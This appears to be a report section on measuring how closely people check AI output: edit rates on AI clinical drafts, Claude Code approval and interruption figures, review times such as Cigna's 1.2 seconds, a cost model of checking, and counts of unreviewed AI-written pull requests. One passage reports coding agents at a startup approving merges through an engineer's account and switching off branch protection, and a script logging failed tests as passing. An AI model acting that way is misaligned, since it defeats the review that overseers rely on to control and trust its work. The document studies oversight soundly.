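Measured reliance on AI drafts depends on whether one counts all replies that started from a draft or only those that kept some of its text. In the Dutch field study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started 529 of these (58%) from the AI's draft and the rest from a blank reply. Only 227 of the replies that began as drafts, or about 25% of all messages, kept more than 10% of the suggested text.

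A heavily edited text can still contain the AI's main claim, and a lightly edited one may have had a thorough check. One draft in the Dutch study told a patient that norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and advised sending a sample after that. The clinician rewrote almost every sentence, adding sympathy and good wishes. She also recommended waiting four weeks after the virus. For the patient's care, the new waiting time was probably the most important change in the message, yet it accounted for only a few of the altered words. (The published example doesn't give the clinician's sex or her reasons.)

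Shortening a text also produces large edit figures. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a 103-word draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain, which the physician replaced with a 59-word reply. That takes at least 44 deletions. Under the scribe vendor's formula, this would be a change of at least 75%, even if the physician only cut words.

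The Davis pilot is unusual in having data on both edits and errors. For the 960 notes with edit data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Separately, physicians rated the quality of 356 drafts, of which 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could do serious harm if uncorrected. If the 143 unedited notes had contained such errors equally often, about eight would have gone into patients' records with a serious error. The real number may well be lower, because physicians presumably tended to leave good drafts alone. The bound is uninformative here, because physicians edited 85% of the notes and only about 5% had a serious error.

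Some of the most dangerous errors take very little editing to fix. One draft in the pilot wrongly stated that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. A physician could fix that by changing five words, less than 2% of a 300-word note. A colleague who rewrote half the note for style could easily leave the mistake in. Omissions were the most common error, affecting 18% of the drafts, and they are easy to miss because there is nothing on the page to correct.

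Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, since a change may be an early sign that they have become less vigilant. Such a change is a good reason to investigate further. But the share of unedited notes will also rise if the scribe improves, so the hospital would have to keep rating the quality of a sample of drafts to know which had happened.

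### Separating cosmetic from substantive edits

A more informative edit rate counts only substantive edits, which change what a reader would believe or do. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this. The researchers compared the AI drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Software marked every word that differed, and they grouped the changes into 713 passages, each long enough for its clinical meaning to be clear. Eight coders then labelled what each passage changed.

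Most of the edits concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, with some passages counted in more than one category. Changes of terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were much less common. The edits ranged from substantive to cosmetic. One clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg twice a day, and another shortened "right arm" to "R arm".

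Guo and colleagues set out to describe edits, and every note in their sample had at least one. Their data therefore can't show how many notes clinicians passed unchanged, or that clinicians check most AI notes for substance. The coders also agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Some categories are debatable too. The researchers filed a change from "due to" to "likely due to" under style, but it turns an established cause into a probable one, which might lead another doctor to order a further test.

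An office could adapt the method by having two people independently judge whether the edits in a random sample of edited items were substantive, meaning that they changed a fact, an amount, an instruction or the degree of certainty. Suppose one team edits 600 of its 1,000 AI-drafted letters, and 15% of the edited letters in the sample have a substantive change. A second team edits 200 of its 1,000, and half of the edited letters have one. The first team edits three times as many letters, but it makes substantive edits to 9% of all its letters, compared with 10% for the second team.

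Counting only substantive edits excludes changes to greetings and commas, but it still doesn't yield a catch rate. A substantive edit may correct an error, introduce one or replace one acceptable answer with another. Substantive edits and rejections together give an override rate like the one in the formula, which also counts both good catches and needless changes.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

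The largest published figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before actions such as running a command. It can also ask the user to approve a plan for a whole task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

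Anthropic concludes that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Unless more than 3% of the commands deserved rejection, a rejection rate of 3% doesn't prove that users let bad ones through. Anthropic doesn't report that share for ordinary use, and it could be far below 3%, in which case users might be rejecting every bad command and some harmless ones.

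The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve whatever the agent puts in front of them, but it doesn't reliably show whether they read plans more carefully than single commands. A plan may reflect a misunderstanding of the task, take an approach the user dislikes or do more than the user wanted, so a much larger share of plans than of single commands probably deserves rejection. Users could read both with the same care and still reject plans far more often.

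The 97% approval rate also excludes prompts that users have turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If users mostly turn off harmless prompts, the remaining ones should be riskier than average, which makes a 97% approval rate more worrying. But users who still see many prompts may also be more cautious. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

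Anthropic published the 97% figure when it announced that an automated check, which blocks commands it classifies as dangerous, was replacing manual approval as the default on several of its plans. The company was arguing for that change, so it had an interest in making manual approval look weak. This doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the word "reflexively", which is an interpretation. Anthropic has better evidence for that interpretation from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, because the company knew which command was dangerous.

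Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had given a more favourable picture of its users' oversight, based on other figures. It reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 use it in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent also rises, from about 5% to around 9%. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

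In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving each step beforehand and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that manual approvals can fall while supervision remains good. An approval rate also leaves out other ways programmers check the work, such as running and testing the finished code.

However, these figures could have less flattering explanations. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps pass without intervening. Anthropic itself mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users start out approving every action because that was the default setting. People who continue for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation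 from the start than those who quit after ten.

An interruption rate, like an override rate, combines interventions that catch errors with interventions that have nothing to do with them. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7%, the user had already received enough help to carry on alone. If the same proportions held for experienced users, they would be interrupting to add context or correct something in about 3% of turns.

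Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because staff were getting careless. However, Claude classified the successes here too, and a task counted as successful may still contain an error that nobody has found.

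## Review time per item

The records behind override and edit rates usually carry time stamps, so an organization can often estimate how long its reviewers spent on each item. A claims reviewer who approves a four-page decision three seconds after opening it can't have read it. If she approves it after ten minutes, she may have compared it with the claim file, or she may have been on the phone. An organization can therefore use very short review times to identify unchecked items, but it can't assume that the remaining items were checked.

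### What the clocks record

"Review time" can refer to at least four different quantities.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What makes it too long | What makes it too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | from the draft's arrival in the queue to its approval | nights, weekends, other work | almost nothing |
| Screen time | total time the draft is open | interruptions, several drafts open at once | reading on paper or in another system |
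| Active time | screen time minus idle periods | a generous definition of "active" | silent reading without clicks |
| Decision time | from the last opening of the draft to the decision | interruptions | earlier readings, batch approval |

Elapsed time is a poor measure of effort. A draft that arrives at 9:00 and is approved at 16:00 counts as seven hours, even if the reviewer looked at it for 20 seconds. The time a code change waits before merging has the same weakness. But unlike the other three measures, elapsed time includes any check of the draft, wherever the reviewer does it, because the check has to happen between the draft's creation and its approval. If a clerk approves a draft four seconds after the AI produced it, she can't have checked it on screen or on paper.

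Elapsed time also differs from the labour a review takes. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), one person logged 1,176 minutes of active work screening 1,131 records for a literature review, or 1.04 minutes per record. A team that shared the task needed 1,628 minutes, or 1.44 per record. The team's figure adds up its members' working times, and the researchers caution that it is not calendar time.

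Measuring active time requires a rule for how much inactivity means that the reader has left. Hospitals have the most experience with this, because their record systems log clinicians' actions. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies based on such logs. Epic, a large supplier of these systems, counts time as active only if clicks or keystrokes are less than five seconds apart. Researchers who made their own rules allowed gaps of 30 seconds to five minutes.

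The choice of inactivity cutoff can greatly change the measured review time. Imagine a reviewer who reads a draft for 80 seconds, scrolls down, reads for another 60 seconds, scrolls again, takes a four-minute phone call and then approves the draft. She has read for 140 seconds. Her measured active time is almost zero with a five-second cutoff, 140 seconds with a 90-second cutoff and 380 seconds with a five-minute cutoff. In 17 of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, the researchers warned that their measures might underestimate use of the system, for example because people can read without clicking. In only eight did the researchers report validating their measures, for example against screen recordings or clinicians' own reports.

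Decision time can miss earlier readings. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a San Diego study of AI-drafted replies to patients, measured read time from when the physician most recently selected the message to the click that started a reply. If a physician read the message in the morning, looked up the test results and came back to answer after lunch, read time would include only the second reading.

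Handling drafts in batches distorts the figures even more. A reviewer who reads 20 printed drafts in an hour and then approves them all with one click may appear to have spent a fraction of a second on each. If she instead leaves all 20 open in separate tabs for an hour, she may appear to have done 20 hours of reading. Adding up each person's recorded time for the day makes this second error easy to find, because the total should not exceed the hours they worked.

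Checks outside the system, such as phoning the claimant, opening the policy in another program or asking a colleague, are harder to find. Rule and colleagues found 22 studies that mentioned work outside the record system as a limitation. Before an organization treats short review times as evidence, someone should watch a few reviewers work and note which other sources they use.

### Why a long time proves little

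Even an accurate measure of active time doesn't show what the reviewer was thinking about. She may have read for style, as in the example of the two grant officers, or reread the same paragraph because she was tired. People can also think hard about a wrong recommendation and still accept it.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people rely on AI more sensibly when more is at stake. The 52 participants diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation, which was wrong for 12 of the 40 pictures. One group believed the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus, while the other believed it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50.

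The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it gave the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong, and the odds roughly tripled with each standard deviation increase in decision time. In the high-stakes group, Johnson's estimates show practically no difference from taking longer. The study was small and used online volunteers, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

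### Setting a floor

A floor is the shortest time in which a check is possible. The best way to set one is to time careful reviews. The claims department could draw 50 drafts at random and ask experienced reviewers to compare each with the claim file, using a written list of what to verify and working without a deadline. Suppose the reviews take eight minutes on average and never less than four. The department might then set the floor at three minutes, to allow for people who work faster when nobody is timing them, and count every draft with a shorter review as unchecked. Simple and complicated claims would need separate floors.

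Published timings can serve as a rough check on an organization's review times. *For the record*, a review of speech-based documentation in healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians needed a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. A clinic where physicians approve such notes after 15 seconds would need to explain the difference.

An organization that has no timed reviews can at least calculate how long the text takes to read. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. A 350-word letter therefore takes about 88 seconds. If 200 of those words are standard paragraphs that the reviewer knows by heart, the remaining 150 take 38 seconds. Many people read faster than average, so a cautious analyst might halve that to 19 seconds. This minimum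 identifies only the most blatant cases, because it allows no time for opening the file.

In the San Diego study, read time rose by 21.8% when physicians received AI drafts, while reply time didn't change significantly. In the group that got the drafts first, the median read time went from 26 to 31 seconds. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, five seconds is enough for about 20 words, but two of the drafts published with the study have 103 and 160 words. Physicians may still have read the drafts, because the log would count any reading after they clicked "Start with Draft" as reply time. In the Dutch study of the same kind of tool, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who kept much of the draft spent less time writing but more time between opening a message and acting on it, so their total time was about the same. A manager should therefore time the whole task rather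 than one stage of it.

Researchers in educational testing have worked for decades on a similar problem, which is that some students answer too fast to have considered the question. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses a common rule that treats an answer as too fast if it takes less than 10% of the mean response time for that question, with the threshold capped at ten seconds. This rule is unsuitable for an office's ordinary logs because if reviewers became careless, their mean time would fall and the threshold would fall with it. A threshold based on timed careful reviews would stay fixed.

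No floor perfectly separates checked items from unchecked ones. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, explain that the times of rapid guesses and considered answers overlap, so any cut-off puts some answers in the wrong group. They cite a study in which several methods misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of answers. A low floor will miss many unchecked items but will rarely label a checked one as unchecked, so the resulting count of unchecked items is a minimum.

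If a manager enforced the floor by disabling the approve button for three minutes, many reviews would probably last just over three minutes, and the department would lose the ability to tell a quick approval from a check. Persic-Beck, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*, studied a German vocational test that blocked the button for the next question for two seconds. The block hindered rapid responses but hardly changed how people behaved.

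### The capacity test

An organization can also learn something without timing individual items, by comparing the hours available for review with the hours that proper review would take. The claims department's 480 review hours a month come to 28,800 minutes, or 2.9 for each of its 10,000 drafts. If a real check takes eight minutes, then

largest possible share checked = minutes available ÷ (items × minutes per check) = 28,800 ÷ (10,000 × 8) = 36%

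At least 6,400 drafts a month must therefore go out without a full check, however conscientious the reviewers are. Batch approvals and reading on paper don't affect the result, because it uses total working time rather than time stamps. But if that total leaves out some hours, such as evenings when reviewers take drafts home, the true maximum is higher than 36%.

The calculation also assumes that *every* check takes eight minutes. If that is only an average, reviewers could check more drafts by choosing the quick ones. Suppose half the drafts take four minutes and half take 12. Checking all 5,000 quick ones would use 20,000 minutes, and the remaining 8,800 minutes would be enough for 733 of the others, so reviewers could check 57% of the drafts. An analyst who wants a firm upper limit should start with the items that are quickest to check.

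When reviewers can check only a limited share of drafts, the share of errors they catch can be higher or lower than that limit. If they are good at spotting suspicious drafts, they could examine 36% of drafts and find well over 36% of the errors. They could also miss most of the errors in the drafts they examine.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends running this test continuously, by comparing the median review time with the time a reviewer has for each decision and tracking the length of the queue. The trend matters because AI can increase the amount of material much faster than an organization can hire reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. It cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers that passed peer review at two large computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were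 probably made up. That fits the argument, but the estimate doesn't show that reviewers missed the references for lack of time, and reviewers may have missed false references before AI too.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figure on review time comes from rule-based software rather than modern AI. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. It flagged claims for tests and procedures that weren't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

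At average reading speed, 1.2 seconds is enough for about five words. By the capacity test, the doctors could have given one minute to at most 2% of the claims, even if they had spent no time on the rest. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in two months, which would take roughly 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At one minute each, it would have taken her about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

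Former Cigna doctors described approving denials in batches, and one said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The witnesses add to the evidence from the timing data and explain why the times were so short.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reported that members of Cigna health plans later sued the company in California over the system.

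The 1.2-second review time is strong evidence of unchecked reliance on the software's output, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica describes one patient whose denial was overturned seven months after his blood test, when an outside doctor found that the test had been necessary. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so the number of successful appeals would be a poor guide to the number of errors.

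### Shorter reviews may be sensible

Muney defended the system on grounds of cost, because examining a small claim can cost more than paying it. Similarly, if an AI makes fewer mistakes than it did last year, a reviewer who still spends the same time on every draft is wasting some of it, so a fall in review time could be a sign of good judgment.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, works out how much checking is worthwhile. His model uses the error rate, q, and four other quantities:

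- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking a draft.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once found.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, no matter who has to spend them.

He assumes that the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k)

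With k = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. Each extra minute finds less than the one before. The reviewer's aim is to minimize the total time, which includes the checking, the repairs and the cost of errors that escape:

total minutes = V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Finding an error saves c − R minutes, so another minute of checking pays as long as it is expected to save more than one minute later. The best checking time is the point where the two are equal:

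V = k × ln(q/q\*), where q\* = k ÷ (c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and q\* is the error rate at which checking stops paying. If q is below q\*, the best policy is not to check at all. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to repair it and ten hours to deal with one that escapes (k = 5, R = 10, c = 600). The threshold is then 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. Applied to 10,000 drafts, his formulas give these results:

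| Error rate (q) | Best checking time | Catch rate (s) | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 4% | 7.8 minutes | 79% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

The last column shows that the number of escaped errors stays the same as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, because an ideal reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time. A low catch rate can be reasonable. If only 1% of drafts are wrong and the model's assumptions hold, a reviewer who spends under a minute per draft and misses 85% of the errors is doing the right thing.

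The same reviewer would spend too little time on each draft if the error rate were higher than she believed. Suppose Lijo's values for k, R and c apply to the claims department, and its reviewers spend 2.9 minutes on every draft, which would be the best time for an error rate of about 1.5%. At the actual rate of 4%, they catch 44% of the errors and let 225 through, 140 more than an ideal reviewer would. Catching those 140 would take roughly 810 more hours of checking a month but save about 1,400 hours later.

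Lijo shows that trusting the AI too much is generally worse than trusting it too little. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, provided the true rate is more than ten times the threshold. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes. In his example, an organization would need 352 consecutive error-free audited drafts to justify not checking at all.

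### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. It checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and Lijo had inserted one wrong figure into some of them. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error it missed as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contained an error.

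When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose, but the increase was abrupt, whereas the formula predicts a gradual one. In 96% of the reviews, it looked up either none of the figures or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or higher it checked them all.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the correct rate, it let no errors through. The false rate did harm only by reducing lookups, since the reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% rate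 as unverified and then checked nothing.

These results support the claim that trusting an AI too much makes review faster and worse, at least for this one model. They are weak evidence about human reviewers, who are rarely told how much each mistake counts and may not act on it when they are. The experiment also did not properly test the prediction that escaped errors stay constant as the AI improves, because a complete check of nine lookups always revealed the error.

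### What the result assumes

The formulas hold only if a draft contains at most one important error, a repair doesn't introduce another, and the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. Lijo finds that if she instead stops at the first error, escaped errors don't stay constant but fall somewhat as the AI gets worse, from 0.84% of drafts at an error rate of 2% to 0.60% at 30%. The model also leaves out false alarms.

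The exponential curve is a stronger assumption. It makes the first minute of checking the most productive, so even a brief look has some value. In the claims department, the reviewer may need three minutes to open the file and find the relevant clause, and would catch almost nothing before then. Lijo tried other curves and found that the logarithmic formula fails for them, but excessive trust still never improves the work.

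The model also holds k fixed as the AI improves. But if a better system's errors are harder to spot, as Ibrahim and colleagues expect, k will rise as q falls. Suppose the error rate halves from 4% to 2% and the time to find an error doubles from five minutes to ten. The threshold then rises to 1.7%, the best checking time falls to under two minutes, and about 169 errors escape instead of 85, even though the AI makes half as many.

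Reviewers must also know the current error rate, q, so a department that cuts its review time because "the AI has got better" needs a recent estimate of q.

The answer also depends on whose time is counted. Lijo counts the time anyone loses to an escaped error, but an insurer may count only its own. Suppose an appeal takes an insurer's staff 200 minutes and only 5% of wrongly refused customers appeal. A wrong refusal then takes an average of ten minutes of staff time, no more than correcting the draft would have taken. If the insurer counts only that time, it should never check a refusal, however often the AI is wrong.

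## AI-written code merged with little scrutiny

Software teams keep unusually detailed records of code review. Researchers have used these records to measure how much AI-written code teams merge with little scrutiny. Their figures range from 5.5% to 87%, mostly because they counted different things.

### From pull request to merge

A developer or an AI agent edits a separate copy of a project's code and opens a pull request, a request to merge the edits into the main version. Automated tests usually run at this point. Colleagues can comment on particular lines, ask for revisions or approve the change before someone merges it. A team can also turn on branch protection, a setting that blocks a merge until certain conditions are met, such as a passing test and an approval from someone other than the author.

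On GitHub, the hosting platform in most of this research, an approval records an account, a version of the code and a time. Auditors take it as evidence that a second person examined the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this assumption failed at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead and AI coding agents work through the engineers' own GitHub accounts. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version, excluding routine bot updates, had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, and nobody recorded which.

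An approval can also apply to the wrong version if the author adds code after the review. Manji therefore counts a merge as properly approved only if the approval and the passing test both came before the merge and both refer to the exact version merged. Of the 332 merges between 28 September and 16 October, 24 did not qualify. The causes included agents that switched off branch protection for individual merges and a script that recorded failed tests as passing.

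Measurements based on GitHub records probably misclassify checked code as unchecked more often than the reverse. A developer who reads and runs an agent's code on her own computer before she opens the pull request has checked it, but GitHub doesn't record that.

### How much of the code AI writes

Calculating what share of AI-written code escaped review requires knowing which code AI wrote. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that developers at over 400 companies put AI's share of their code at 51.9% on average in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% in the first. DX, which measures developer productivity, defines AI-written code as code that AI generated without major human rewrites. It treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work people hand to AI rather than as a count of lines. Developers may exaggerate if they think their managers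 reward AI use, and they may leave out code from agents that work without supervision.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that attaches a "created-by-ai" label to pull requests. The share with this label rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026. The researchers don't know how the company decides what to label, and its records aren't fully consistent. Of 113 developers with no logged use of the company's two main AI tools, 36 had written at least one pull request with the label.

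At Bashi AI, only 229 of 786 merged pull requests (29%) were marked as involving an agent. Manji adds 428 unmarked ones from the account that most of the agents used, raising the share to 84%. Saved transcripts confirmed that an agent had opened 330 of the 342 that Manji could check. Counting only the marked pull requests would have missed almost two thirds of the agents' work.

Public statements by large AI companies often measure something other than the share of code written by AI. He and colleagues cite a Google report that put adoption of AI tools at 90% in 2025, but adoption measures who uses the tools, not how much code comes from them. Manji cites Anthropic's statement that it merges over 30,000 changes a day, which is a volume rather than a share.

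Even accurate figures for the share of AI-written code can differ, depending on whether they count changes or lines. Suppose a team merges ten changes of 100 lines each, and AI writes half the lines in eight of them. AI contributed to 80% of the changes but wrote 40% of the code.

The share of code written by AI does not measure how much scrutiny that code gets. A team that merges AI-written code unread relies more on unchecked output than a team whose engineers test every change, even if AI writes only 10% of the first team's code and 90% of the second's. But the share does affect how much there is to review. According to DX, the median pull request at the companies it surveyed grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026.

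### Counts of unreviewed pull requests

The largest figure for agents' work as a whole comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Stars are bookmarks by users and a rough sign of popularity. The paper found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests. Another 22.7% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and at least one human took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. Of the 12,975 pull requests with a review, 4,034 had both human and AI reviewers, which is 31%, although the paper's text gives 40.34%.

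Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, studied pull requests that people had written with an AI agent. Of those merged, 79% had no review or comment from anyone except bots and the person who opened them, compared with 19.8% of merged pull requests without AI in the same projects. For contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, the paper's summary gives the unreviewed share as approximately 80%, but its counts (11,817 of 13,618) make it 86.8%. With human-written code, such newcomers usually got more feedback than established contributors.

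*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, 5.5%. The researchers started with 11,048 agent-written pull requests and removed those without human comments, which excluded many of the cases that other studies count as unreviewed. They then read 364 of the merged ones. In 20 of these (5.5%), the traces were missing or too ambiguous to classify. In another 79.1%, they saw no sign that a reviewer's feedback had led to a revision or that a reviewer had corrected the code directly. The 5.5% is therefore not the share of AI code that nobody looked at, and neither is the 79.1%, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to change.

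*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 public projects. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without human review. By February 2026, only 13% did. These figures count every project equally, whether it had two pull requests or 2,000. Across all merged pull requests, the unreviewed share of agents' work fell from over 50% to roughly 12%, slightly below the figure of about 14% for human work.

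### Why the figures differ so much

Silent approvals account for some of the difference. Duma and colleagues classify a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they cannot tell from their data whether somebody read and approved it without commenting. Their sample also includes pull requests that nobody merged. Those without comments count towards the 61.4%, even though they added no unchecked code to any project.

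A bigger difference is whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. In Gao and colleagues' data, when the agent's own bot account had opened the pull request, people merged only 1.7% without human feedback, compared with 79% when a person had opened it. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a new feature and comments on the result. Her comment counts as outside feedback if the agent opened the pull request, but not if she opened it herself. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as which agents people used, so this rule probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

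Agarwal and colleagues show that a conclusion can reverse depending on whether the agent or the developer who ran it counts as the author. In the average project, the person who opened the pull request was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agents' pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. Somebody else took part in 25.4% of the agents' pull requests and 48.0% of the human ones, so agents' work seems to get much less independent review if the developer counts as the author. But if the agent counts as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of the agents' pull requests had independent human review, compared with 48.0% of the human ones.

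For measuring unchecked reliance, whether the developer who requested the code examined it matters more than her title. She may well be the best person to review it because she knows what she asked for, but she may also be the least likely to notice that she asked for the wrong thing. One-person oversight is the norm. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that a single developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work in 78.9% of pull requests.

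The choice of projects matters at least as much. In the projects for which Duma and colleagues had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Their counts imply a figure of 74% for the remaining projects. In the projects with both kinds, humans took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) estimates that differences between projects account for about 77% of the variation in whether an agent's pull request draws any review or comment. A company can therefore learn very little about its own teams from an average over all of GitHub.

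However, not all the evidence points to project habits. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compares 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors who couldn't merge their own work. Human-written requests got an external review in 82.7% of cases and agent-written ones in 63.6%. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for change size, the presence of tests and project popularity. They didn't compare requests within the same project, though, so local habits could still explain part of the gap.

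The 61.4% and 79% may describe an early period of experimentation better than current practice. Duma, Gao, Peralta and their colleagues all used AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests that other researchers published in 2025. Agarwal and colleagues report that over half of agents' merged work had no human review in mid-2025, and that this share fell steeply in the following months. The mix of agents also affects an average. Peralta and colleagues saw no feedback loop in 165 of 167 merged pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, compared with 11 of 49 by GitHub's Copilot.

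Developers report stricter habits than most of these counts suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. Review records provide some support for this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a second article on the same survey, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code. But that analysis leaves out every pull request that nobody discussed, so reviewers could be stricter with the AI code they examine and still merge a lot of it unexamined.

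### Three shares from the same hundred pull requests

Consider an invented team that merges 100 agent-written pull requests in a month, all opened from the developers' own accounts.

| Recorded activity before the merge | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Comments from an AI reviewer only | 30 |
| A colleague's approval without any comment | 25 |
| Comments only from the developer who ran the agent | 10 |
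| Written comments from a colleague | 15 |

By Duma and colleagues' definition, a pull request receives low scrutiny if nobody, human or AI, comments on it. That gives 20 + 25, or 45%. Gao and colleagues accept a colleague's silent approval as scrutiny but ignore bots and the person who opened the request. Their rule gives 20 + 30 + 10, or 60%. He and colleagues call a review substantive only if it includes a comment from a human other than the pull request's author. By that standard, 85% of the pull requests had no substantive review.

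Only 20 of the pull requests count as low-scrutiny under all three definitions. If the team installed an AI reviewer that commented on every pull request, the first share would drop from 45% to zero while the other two stayed at 60% and 85%, even though no person would be reading more code than before.

None of the three figures is the share of unchecked items. The developer may have thoroughly tested six of the 20 pull requests with no activity before submitting them, and the colleague may have opened the code in ten of the 25 silent approvals. The team would do better to publish all five counts than to choose one percentage, and then to investigate a random sample from each row. It should also separate large changes from small ones, because silently approving a spelling correction is no cause for concern.

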